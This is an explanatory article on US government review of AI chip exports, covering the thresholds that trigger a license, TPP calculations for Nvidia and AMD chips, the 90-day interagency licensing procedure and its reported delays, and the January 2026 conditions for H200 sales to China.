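# Government Security Review of AI Chip Purchases and the Delays Caused by Export Controls

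## Which AI chip purchases a government reviews

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. The same chips can help design weapons or run surveillance systems, so some governments review sales of the most powerful ones before they can ship. In the United States, the seller applies for an export license, which permits a named seller to send specified goods to a named buyer, usually with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on applications and writes the rules, which are part of the Export Administration Regulations. These rules matter well beyond the United States because most advanced AI chips depend on US technology in their design or manufacture. China also runs a review, but as the buyer's government.

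### From the chip designer to the AI developer

The chips in a large purchase go through several companies before anyone trains a model on them. Nvidia, the leading designer, relies on a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make the silicon. The foundry or a separate packaging company then joins the silicon to fast memory. Server makers build machines around the packaged chips. Dell's PowerEdge XE9680 server, for example, uses an Nvidia board that carries eight chips. A data center operator installs the servers and connects them to power, cooling and a network. The AI developer may own the data center or only rent time on the chips.

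A government can step in at nearly every one of these handovers, starting at the foundry. When a foundry or packager wants to ship an advanced logic chip, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that it is a controlled data center chip unless the company shows otherwise. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) gives three ways to do so. A chip designer whom BIS has approved or authorized can attest to the chip's performance. A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, can attest that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packaging company can also attest that the package is under that limit. Outside these three routes, the foundry or packager may not rely on a statement about the chip's classification from the end user or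 another party to the sale. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these routes for designers from countries that need a license for AI chips, so that they cannot easily use a factory in a third country to get chips they could not buy.

Most reviews happen when finished chips or servers cross a border. The rules cover the first export from the United States, a reexport (from one foreign country to another) and an in-country transfer (to a new holder inside one foreign country). The first buyer of a lawfully exported server can therefore need a license to resell it.

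Export controls long applied to computing hardware but not to remote use of it. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. Chinese developers could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not import, until BIS restricted the largest of these arrangements in November 2026.

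### The four facts that trigger a license

Whether a purchase needs a license depends on the chip's performance, its destination, its end use, and where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. Price doesn't matter, and under most of the rules neither does the size of the order, because BIS measures performance chip by chip. Usually, the chip must first be powerful enough, and then any one of the other three factors can trigger the license requirement.

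**Performance.** BIS lists controlled AI chips under classification number 3A090. A chip falls in the upper tier of that entry if its total processing performance (TPP), a regulatory measure of computing power, is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 reaches the density limit if its area is about 270 square millimeters or less. Without the density test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from a larger number of small, efficient chips. A lower tier covers chips somewhat below these limits, and parallel entries cover servers that contain controlled chips. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming cards, are excluded from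 the entry if their TPP is under 4,800. At 4,800 or above, they may qualify for a license exception, a standing permission that replaces the individual license.

**Destination.** Exporters need a license to send controlled chips to countries in US Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for a few that the United States also counts among its closer partners. Group D:5 lists arms-embargoed countries, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), citing the risk of diversion, the movement of chips to an unauthorized buyer or use. Companies with a US parent are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files certain reports.

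Since November 17, 2023, a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country has needed a license to receive covered AI chips anywhere outside the United States. A Chinese group therefore cannot avoid the requirement by ordering through a European subsidiary. This headquarters test applies to fewer countries than the test based on the chips' destination. Cambodia left Group D:5 in February 2026 but stayed in D:1, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier reported in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Chips going to Cambodia therefore still need a license, but a Cambodian company buying chips for a site in Germany no longer needs one.

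**End use.** Some license requirements depend on how the hardware will be used. The first chip controls, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), included one on items intended for a supercomputer in China. Because that control depends on the machine a part will go into, it can also cover less advanced components. The November 2026 rule added a second end use, in data centers anywhere in the world that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" of that use, and the operator may need one if the use changes after delivery.

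Whether an order of Nvidia H200 servers for a data center in Frankfurt needs a license depends on who owns the data center and who will use it. A German owner serving ordinary European customers does not need one. The German subsidiary of a Chinese group needs one under the parent test, and a German owner that plans to rent most of the site to a Chinese AI developer needs one under the end-use test. If the German owner builds in Kuala Lumpur instead, the destination alone makes a license necessary, whoever the customers are.

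BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that may receive controlled US goods only under license. A buyer on that list needs a license even where the four facts would not require one. Whether BIS grants the license depends on its review policy, which is separate from the rules on who needs one.

### Calculating total processing performance

BIS defines TPP by a short formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

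MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third, a basic step in AI arithmetic. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts this step as two operations. Data sheets list 2 × MacTOPS as TOPS or TFLOPS, so TPP is that figure multiplied by the number of bits in each input. Including the bit length corrects for the fact that chips run faster on shorter numbers. A rate of 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers gives a TPP of 4,800, as does a rate of 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

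If a chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest value that any of them gives. The calculation must use the data sheet's speed for "dense" matrices. Nvidia's chips can skip some of the zeros in a suitably arranged "sparse" matrix, which doubles the advertised speed, but BIS disregards that gain.

The second instruction matters a good deal for the H200. Nvidia's data sheet (2023) lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, footnoted "with sparsity". Half of that is 1,979 trillion, which is also the dense rate in *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a specification page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit rate is 1,979 trillion with sparsity and about 989.5 trillion without, and multiplying the latter by 16 gives the same TPP. Using the 8-bit rate with sparsity would give 31,664. That error would put the H200 over the limit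 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened case-by-case review of sales to China only to chips with a TPP under 21,000.

For Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, Nvidia's *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026) lists 72 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for an eight-chip server, or 36 quadrillion for dense operations. The dense figure works out to 4,500 trillion per chip, which matches SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*. Multiplying 4,500 by the input length of 8 bits gives a TPP of 36,000. The TPP is the same for 4-bit operations, because the chip performs them twice as fast but their inputs are half as long.

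The figure varies among Blackwell products, however. Nvidia rates each chip slightly higher in the GB200, which pairs two Blackwell chips with an ordinary processor. The later B300 differs more. Nvidia raised its dense 4-bit speed by half but left its 8-bit speed unchanged, so the 4-bit format now produces the larger TPP, which is the one that counts.

| Chip | Dense operations per second (trillions) | Bits | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold |
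|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 7.5 |
| GB200, per Blackwell chip | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 | 8.3 |
| B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 11.3 |

All four far exceed the performance threshold. There is seldom any doubt that current data center chips do, so the outcome depends on where the chips are going, who owns the buyer and how the buyer will use them.

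### Why US rules apply to chips made abroad

The US Bureau of Industry and Security claims authority over a chip made in Taiwan, mounted in a server in Mexico and sold to a buyer in Thailand, even though the chip may never enter the United States. The bureau's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* subject an item made abroad to US export regulations if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory that is itself such a product or whose major components are. An advanced chip can meet the test through the software used to design it or the machines used to make it.

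The rule has several versions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security distinguishes by the technology used, the resulting product, and the destination or user. The version for advanced computing chips applies to every destination. A chip covered by the rule is subject to the regulations but does not necessarily need a license. To find out whether it does, the exporter must check the classification, destination, end user and end use, as it would for a chip shipped from the United States. Many foreign-made items need no license.

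In June 2026, BIS penalized two German subsidiaries of the engineering company Bosch that had supplied sensors and automotive software for Huawei, the Chinese technology company. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS found that equipment and microcontrollers in the German plants were direct products of US technology and major components of those plants. Since Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates were the end users, it needed US licenses for goods produced in Germany, and it paid about $36 million for not having them. The case involved an older version of the rule, aimed at Huawei, and no AI chips, but it used the same reasoning, that a product can fall under US controls because of the equipment in the factory that made it.

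### How the rules developed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced controls in October 2022 on advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and supercomputers in China. It gave little notice, and later argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts. A year after the first controls, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the performance thresholds, widened the list of destinations and added the parent test.

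In January 2025, the Biden administration took its last major step, the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended the license requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. The closest allies were exempt, most other countries could expect approval, and China and similar destinations could expect refusal. The rule also controlled the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply in full. On May 13, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

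The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters had to work out which parts still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 parent test for the most powerful chips into its own worldwide requirement, so it was unclear whether the test had lapsed with the rest of the rule. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the test had not lapsed. BIS formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

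### Purchases that need no export license

The largest group of unreviewed purchases is domestic. A US company that buys chips for a data center in the United States needs no export license, however many it buys. BIS describes even the parent test as applying to destinations outside the United States, so it does not cover an American subsidiary of a Chinese group that buys chips for an American site. If the owner later ships the servers abroad, the usual export tests apply. US policy also gives domestic buyers priority, since a company that wants to sell H200s to China must certify that the sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States.

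Many foreign purchases need no license either. Since the AI Diffusion Rule ended, a buyer in an allied country outside the listed groups can order the most powerful chips without one, provided that none of the issues above applies to its parent, its customers or its own name.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign takeovers of US businesses, certain smaller investments in companies with sensitive technology or data, and some real estate deals. It does not review orders for servers, because an order is not an investment in a business. A foreign fund that acquired a US data center company and also ordered chips for a data center in its own country could face two separate reviews, by CFIUS for the acquisition and by BIS for the chips. Clearance from one would not count as approval from the other.

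## How a US export license application is decided

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shares decisions on license applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each department can review an application, and disputes among the departments can go as far as the President. President Bill Clinton set up this system in *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), better known as Executive Order 12981. The detailed steps are in *Part 750* of BIS's Export Administration Regulations, mainly in section 750.4. Officially, the process takes at most 90 calendar days, excluding time when certain events pause the count. BIS's November 2026 rule on overseas data centers did not change Part 750, so the new licenses follow the same timetable.

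### What the seller files

The exporter files the application electronically and pays no fee, because Congress has forbidden one. The application lists the chip's classification, the quantity and value, the intended use, and the companies involved, from the purchaser to the end user. The basic rules are in the eCFR's *General instructions for license applications*. Some sales have additional requirements, such as the set of certifications needed for sales to China. By law, the applicant must also give BIS the information it needs to judge whether the export would harm the US defense industrial base, for instance by making a US-made product scarcer for the military.

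Many sellers attach a letter explaining the project. A license covers only the items, uses and parties that the seller described in the application and its letters. A false or misleading statement makes the license void from the day BIS issued it. A seller who isn't sure how BIS classifies a product can ask before applying, and BIS is supposed to answer within 14 days.

The 90 days start when BIS registers the application by entering it into its licensing system. BIS is supposed to register complete applications promptly. If flaws prevent registration and BIS cannot reach the applicant, it returns the application without starting the 90 days.

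### The first 39 days

BIS has nine days after registering an application to complete its initial review. It checks the classification, asks for any missing information, and considers the end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Within those nine days it should approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, return it because no license is needed, or refer it to the other departments.

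Under the regulation, BIS should decide applications without referral where possible. However, each reviewing department has the right to see any application, and BIS can leave one out only if it has waived review of that type of application. The amended order in the U.S. Code gives this right to State, Defense and Energy. The original order also gave it to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the State Department absorbed in 1999. Energy mainly watches for nuclear uses. BIS controls AI chips largely to protect regional stability, which concerns Defense and State.

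After a referral, a department has 10 days to point out missing information and 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If a department sends no recommendation within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection.

Whether 30 days is enough depends partly on what information reviewers can see. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS kept its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a classified website that only a limited number of Defense and Energy staff could open. Energy officials said they did not always know when a report existed. Officials also told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial simply to start the dispute process, because BIS shares more information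 during it.

### When the departments disagree

If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, which has members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. The applicant may present information in person at an open session. The committee's chair, whom the secretary of commerce appoints, considers the recommendations and decides without a vote within 14 days of the deadline for receiving them.

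A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. The appeal must come from a Senate-confirmed official or someone properly acting in such a post. The committee's members are assistant secretaries or their equivalents, and the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration chairs it. The committee decides by majority vote within 11 days. The head of a dissenting department then has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which is made up of the department heads and chaired by the secretary of commerce. The board also decides by majority vote within 11 days. A department head who still disagrees has five days to appeal to the President. If nobody appeals in time, the last decision is final.

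Representatives of the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies sit on all three bodies without a vote. Commerce has the most power in the Operating Committee, where its appointee decides alone, but the other departments can outvote it above that level. The seller has no right to take a case from one committee to the next.

### Two applications, with dates

Suppose BIS registers two applications on December 1, 2026, both for H200 servers going to German-owned data centers in Kuala Lumpur. One owner will serve ordinary European customers. The other plans to rent part of the site to a Chinese AI developer, and the Defense Department objects to that application.

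| Step | Days allowed | Running total | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's initial review and referral | 9 | 9 | December 10, 2026 |
| Recommendations from the departments | 30 | 39 | January 9, 2027 |
| Decision by the Operating Committee's chair | 14 | 53 | January 23 |
| Appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 | 58 | January 28 |
| Advisory Committee's vote | 11 | 69 | February 8 |
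| Appeal to the Export Administration Review Board | 5 | 74 | February 13 |
| Board's vote | 11 | 85 | February 24 |
| Appeal to the President | 5 | 90 | March 1 |

All the departments recommend approval of the undisputed application by January 9, and BIS can issue the license that day. Section 750.4 sets no separate deadline for this last step, so BIS could wait until March 1 to issue the license and still meet the 90-day limit.

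In the disputed application, the Operating Committee's chair sides with the seller on January 23. The Defense Department appeals at every stage, loses both votes and takes the case to the President on March 1. The order and the regulation set no deadline for the President, so an application may still be undecided after 90 days even if every earlier step is on time.

Questions to the seller push these dates back. If BIS forwards a request from Defense on December 18 for a list of tenants, and the seller takes 20 days to answer, those 20 days do not count and the last date in the table becomes March 21.

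### Events that stop the clock

The clock probably stops most often to wait for the applicant. It stops while the seller gathers information or considers conditions that BIS has proposed. It can also stop after BIS announces that it intends to deny a license, so that the seller can negotiate changes and get the foreign parties to agree.

Other pauses involve foreign governments. BIS may run a pre-license check to confirm who the buyer is and whether it is reliable. The United States may also ask the buyer's government for assurances about how the buyer will use the goods, or consult other governments where an international arrangement requires it. An official must request a pre-license check within five days of deciding that it is necessary, and BIS must complete its analysis within five days. Under the executive order, checks and assurances that officials request too late must fit within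 the normal timetable. Congress must also receive 30 days' notice before certain sales to countries that the State Department lists as supporters of terrorism.

Pre-license checks are too rare to explain many long waits. BIS counted 54 of them in its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, compared with about 30,500 applications it processed in calendar 2025.

An internal policy review does not stop the 90-day clock. Some exporters told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that applications for certain countries, mainly China, seemed to wait at the final approval stage for guidance from BIS's leaders. If they are right, the clock kept running during those waits. But they were inferring this from outside BIS, and CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* describes the survey they answered as small and open to self-selection.

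### When BIS misses the limit

An applicant has almost no remedy for a missed deadline. The regulation treats a reviewing department's silence as consent, but it has no such rule for BIS. If 90 days pass without a decision, the application remains pending and the seller still cannot ship.

The 90-day limit is also weaker in law than many descriptions suggest. *Administration of export controls*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains the relevant part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, requires a procedure that ensures "expeditious" decisions and keeps applicants informed of their status. This binding text sets no number of days. The section also expresses the "sense of Congress" that licensing should be consistent with the executive order and that BIS should make its best efforts to decide applications generally within 30 days, but such statements are not normally binding. BIS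 nevertheless calls the 90-day limit a "statutory benchmark", and CSIS describes the act as having codified the order.

Going to court over a delay is also difficult. Clinton's order states that it creates no rights that a party can enforce against the government. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts export control functions, with narrow exceptions, from the general law on judicial review of federal agencies. That law is the usual basis for asking a judge to order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay. A constitutional claim might survive the exemption, but a late license would rarely give grounds for one.

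An appeal within BIS is also poorly suited to challenging a delay. Under BIS's Part 756, a company may appeal an administrative action within 45 days of the date on the written notice, but a pending application produces no notice. In practice, sellers can ask for a status update, complain to Congress or withdraw the application.

### Decisions and appeals

In fiscal 2023, BIS approved 85% of nearly 38,000 license applications and denied 2%. Most of the rest were presumably returned without action.

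An approved license normally lasts four years and sets a maximum quantity and value. The total value shipped may exceed the licensed value by up to 10%, but the number of chips may not exceed the licensed quantity. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice, and can order back a shipment already in transit.

BIS may approve a license with conditions, such as limits on who can use the chips or a requirement to report on them. The seller must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them, and remains responsible for the rest. A reviewing department often accepts a sale because of its conditions, so changing them later can undo a compromise. Defense officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the Operating Committee had agreed to those conditions. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions had repeated the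 exporter's own assurances or had not applied to the transaction. It says it agreed in 2023 to take such disagreements back to the other departments. Commerce also accepted GAO's recommendation that BIS consult those departments before changing conditions.

**Return without action.** BIS sends an application back if the sale needs no license, or if the application has a serious flaw that BIS cannot get corrected. A return is not a denial, but it can delay the applicant as much, because a resubmitted application starts again at day zero.

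When BIS decides to deny a license, it must send the seller a notice of intent to deny within five days. The notice gives the legal basis, the specific concerns as far as secrecy allows, and any changes that might lead BIS to reconsider. The seller has 20 days from the date of the notice to respond. The denial becomes final 45 days after that date, without further notice, unless BIS announces by then that it has changed its decision. For a notice dated January 14, 2027, the response would be due by February 3, and the denial would become final on February 28.

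The seller then has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary of commerce for industry and security, who runs BIS. The under secretary may grant an informal hearing and must decide within "a reasonable time", which the regulation does not define. The denial stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it. The decision on the appeal is final.

### "Is informed" letters

Besides publishing rules, BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company by private notice, known as an "is informed" letter. Several end-use rules allow BIS to tell a company that a particular export now needs a license because there is an unacceptable risk of a prohibited use, such as in a supercomputer in China. BIS may give the notice orally and follow it with a letter within two working days.

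The requirement takes effect immediately and binds only the company that receives the letter. A rival with a similar chip can keep selling until it gets its own letter. BIS does not normally publish the letters, so outsiders tend to learn of them from listed companies' disclosures to investors.

The government has notified Nvidia several times that specific chips need an export license. In August 2022 it told the company that the A100 and H100 needed one for China and Russia, about six weeks before BIS published its first chip controls. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the H20, which it had designed for China to stay within the published limits, now needed a license too, and that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. BIS lists the H20 restriction among its achievements for 2025, but its list of that year's regulatory changes includes no rule on the chip.

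The main argument for these letters is speed, as it was for the short notice BIS gave of its first chip controls. BIS would not have to seek public comment before issuing a published rule either, because Congress has exempted export rules from that usual requirement. But the text of the letters is not public, so customers cannot read the terms that govern their orders, and competitors cannot tell whether they are next.

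A company that receives a letter still has to apply for licenses in the usual way, even if senior officials have promised to grant them. Nvidia said on July 14, 2025 that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20. More than two weeks later, BIS had issued none, according to sources in the Reuters report *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (Marine Link, 2025).

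### Reported practice since 2025

Under the written procedure, licensing officers handle ordinary applications, the assistant secretary chairs the Advisory Committee, and the under secretary's only defined role in licensing is to hear appeals. Previous under secretaries rarely weighed in on individual cases. But Jeffrey Kessler, who became under secretary in March 2025, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, according to several people cited in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report from April 2026 reprinted by TTNews. They said Kessler now has a computer system that speeds up these checks and can block any application.

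According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demands the final word and delays chip licenses, and licensing officers were told soon after the administration took office to suspend all processing. That pause was still in effect in March 2025, according to one person and photographs of an officer's written procedures.

A person familiar with the bureau's operations called this description of Lutnick's involvement false. The person accepted that the administration had taken more control over the bureau's work but denied that this had caused a backlog. Kessler told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause in licensing, according to people familiar with the remarks, but the same person also called the account of that meeting false. Almost everyone on both sides spoke anonymously. No one is reported to have denied that Kessler has the power to block licenses.

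The White House defended closer scrutiny as a deliberate policy. Its spokesman, Kush Desai, described BIS's approach as "nimble and hands-on" and said the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping" sensitive decisions were over. BIS makes a similar case in its annual report, where it counts more than 2,100 licenses that the Biden administration granted for companies on the Entity List and only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The monthly rate fell from about 44 to fewer than two, which suggests that for those companies, at least, policy changed as well as processing speed.

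Personal review is probably lawful in itself, because the executive order leaves final authority over licenses with the secretary of commerce, who can delegate it. A veto would be harder to defend if it overrode a committee decision that no department had appealed, because such decisions are supposed to be final. A veto also weakens the seller's right of appeal, since Kessler could hear the appeal against his own decision unless he delegates it.

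BIS handles more than a hundred licenses a day, so spending five minutes on each would take more than eight hours. Kessler must therefore look closely at only some of them or let others wait. According to several people in the Bloomberg report, Kessler tells companies that complain about delays to simply call to get a license approved. That may help a large chip company with an urgent order, but it makes the result depend on access to one official.

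Contact at lower levels has reportedly become harder. Reuters' sources said Kessler urged staff to limit communication with companies, and that permission to attend meetings with other agencies was hard to get. BIS says its reviews averaged 62 days in 2025, which is within the limit, but many exporters doubt it follows its own rules. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), only 30% of respondents thought BIS kept to its procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47% for other export control agencies.

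Before Kessler took office, Project 2025, a conservative policy plan for a new Republican administration, proposed giving the under secretary "lead authority" over licensing disputes in place of the assistant secretary, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). The review Bloomberg described goes further, because it also covers applications that no department disputes.

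In July 2026, Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked Lutnick and Kessler whether they were personally reviewing applications and whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee still met regularly. If the Operating Committee did not meet, an application on which the departments disagreed would have no regular way forward after day 39.

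## The conditions for selling AI chips to China

Until January 2026, applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China faced a presumption of denial. *BIS Opens Door Increasing AI Chip Exports China*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes refusal under that policy as almost certain. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let approved customers in China buy the H200 and similar chips. BIS wrote this into its regulations on January 15, 2026, and now reviews applications for the H200, AMD's rival MI325X and weaker chips case by case, provided the seller makes a set of certifications. Sellers still need a license, which BIS can refuse even if every certification is in order.

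The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from a third country, and for chips sent to Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. An application to send H200s to Alibaba in Hangzhou is therefore more likely to be approved than one to send them to an Alibaba data center in Kuala Lumpur. Since TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, the seller must import them into the United States first, then export them from there. The laboratory test and the government's 25% share both depend on the chips passing through the United States.

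### Which chips qualify

A chip's TPP must be less than 21,000, and its "total DRAM bandwidth" must be less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM bandwidth is how fast data can move between the chip and its memory. It often matters more than computing power when a trained model is answering users, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. BIS counts memory both inside and outside the chip's package, so a designer cannot get under the limit by moving memory elsewhere on the board.

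The H200 is well under both limits. For the MI325X, AMD lists 2,614.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI325X* confirms this is the dense rate. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 20,919.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (SXM) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
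| H200 NVL | 1,670.5 | 13,364 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| MI350X | 4,614 | At least 36,912 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 NVL is a slower version of the H200, sold as a plug-in card. AMD's next-generation MI350X exceeds both limits, and Nvidia's B200 is well over the TPP limit. The MI325X is only 81 points, or 0.4%, under the TPP limit of 21,000. This suggests that BIS chose the limit to fit AMD's chip, since the H200 would have qualified under a much lower one.

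According to the rule's summary, the chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. This condition would exclude a new chip designed to fall just below the limits, but the regulatory text does not include it.

### What the seller must certify about supply

The application must include the chip's specifications, an explanation of any changes to them since launch, and the number of units the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. The seller can make the required certifications when it applies, or commit to making them before export. If it does neither, BIS returns to the presumption of denial. BIS expected the rule to bring in 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application, but several of the certifications seem likely to take far longer.

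The seller must first show that sales to China will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States, allowing for normal lead times. This covers all of the seller's advanced chips, not only the model it wants to export. If shipping H200s to China would make an American customer wait longer for Blackwell chips, Nvidia cannot truthfully certify that it meets this condition. Even after a license is approved, the seller must hold back any shipment that would delay an American order, so a Chinese buyer with a license may still have to wait.

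The seller must also certify that making chips for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States. BIS asks for "necessary supporting data" but does not define it. Order books, delivery schedules and foundry allocations would be the obvious evidence.

Selling chips already in stock raises few problems here, but new production is harder to justify. According to *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions*, a news report from January 2026, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Newser's *US Allows Nvidia to Sell Advanced AI Chips to China* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that month that the company was increasing production to meet demand from China and elsewhere. To fill the orders beyond its stock, Nvidia would have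 had to show that doing so took no foundry capacity from American customers. This is difficult to prove when global demand for chips exceeds what the foundries can make.

### The 50% cap

Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the shipments of that chip to customers in the United States for use there. The US total runs from the chip's launch to the date of the license application. If Nvidia had shipped 1.2 million H200s to American customers by the day it applied, it could send at most 600,000 to China and Macau, including any it had already sent.

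BIS counts both sides in TPP, so a slower version of a chip uses less of the allowance. An H200 NVL counts as about 0.84 of a standard H200.

Because the cap is half of a chip's US shipments, it is zero for a chip made only for China, as the H20 was. As American customers move to newer chips, US shipments of the H200 will level off, and so will the number that Nvidia may send to China.

Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, thought the cap might be difficult to enforce. One reason is that the count depends on the seller's own records, and a chip designer does not always know where its chips end up. It may sell to a server maker, which sells to a cloud company with data centers in several countries, but only the chips used in the United States count toward the American total. A distributor applying in its own name would also have to get the figures from the chip designer, which could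 slow the application.

### Screening the buyer and its customers

The seller must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No company on the Entity List may take part in the sale. None of the barred users may have remote access to the chips. The seller must also describe the physical security at the buyer's site.

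To support these claims, the seller needs the buyer's written procedures for checking its own customers, commonly called "know your customer" rules. The seller also needs a list from the buyer of every intended customer that will rent the chips over a network and is located, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent, in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

The list may be empty for a company that will use the chips only for its own research. But nearly all of a Chinese cloud provider's customers are in China, so its list could cover most of its business. Those customers will also change during the years that a license normally lasts. This certification is probably the most likely to slow a review, because it depends on a foreign company's willingness to name its clients to the US government.

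Cloud providers and their customers also may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Several leading Chinese developers publish model weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would prevent them from doing so with a model trained on rented H200s. The rule does not mention open publication, so it is unclear whether BIS intended this.

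### Testing by an American laboratory

An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. No company from China or another arms-embargoed country may control it. It confirms that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed are no higher than the application states. It may test a sample of the chips, but it must choose the sample itself.

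The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the tests would verify "performance and security". But the rule lists only performance specifications, so a laboratory could certify chips without looking for hidden functions or ways to tamper with them.

Testing adds time that license statistics will not show, because it can take place after BIS approves the license. Each shipment must be tested, so an order delivered in ten batches needs ten certificates. BIS can also withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Exporters using that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they tell BIS they have chosen another.

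### How the government collects 25%

When Trump announced the H200 sales, he said the United States would receive 25% of their value. Collecting that money directly would have been legally awkward, given the ban on license fees and the Constitution's ban on taxing exports. The administration instead taxed the chips when they entered the United States.

Trump signed the tariff on January 14, 2026, in a proclamation published as the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It took effect the next day, together with the BIS rule. The tariff is 25% of a chip's value, and it applies within two narrow bands of performance:

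- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which fits the standard H200
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second, which fits the MI325X

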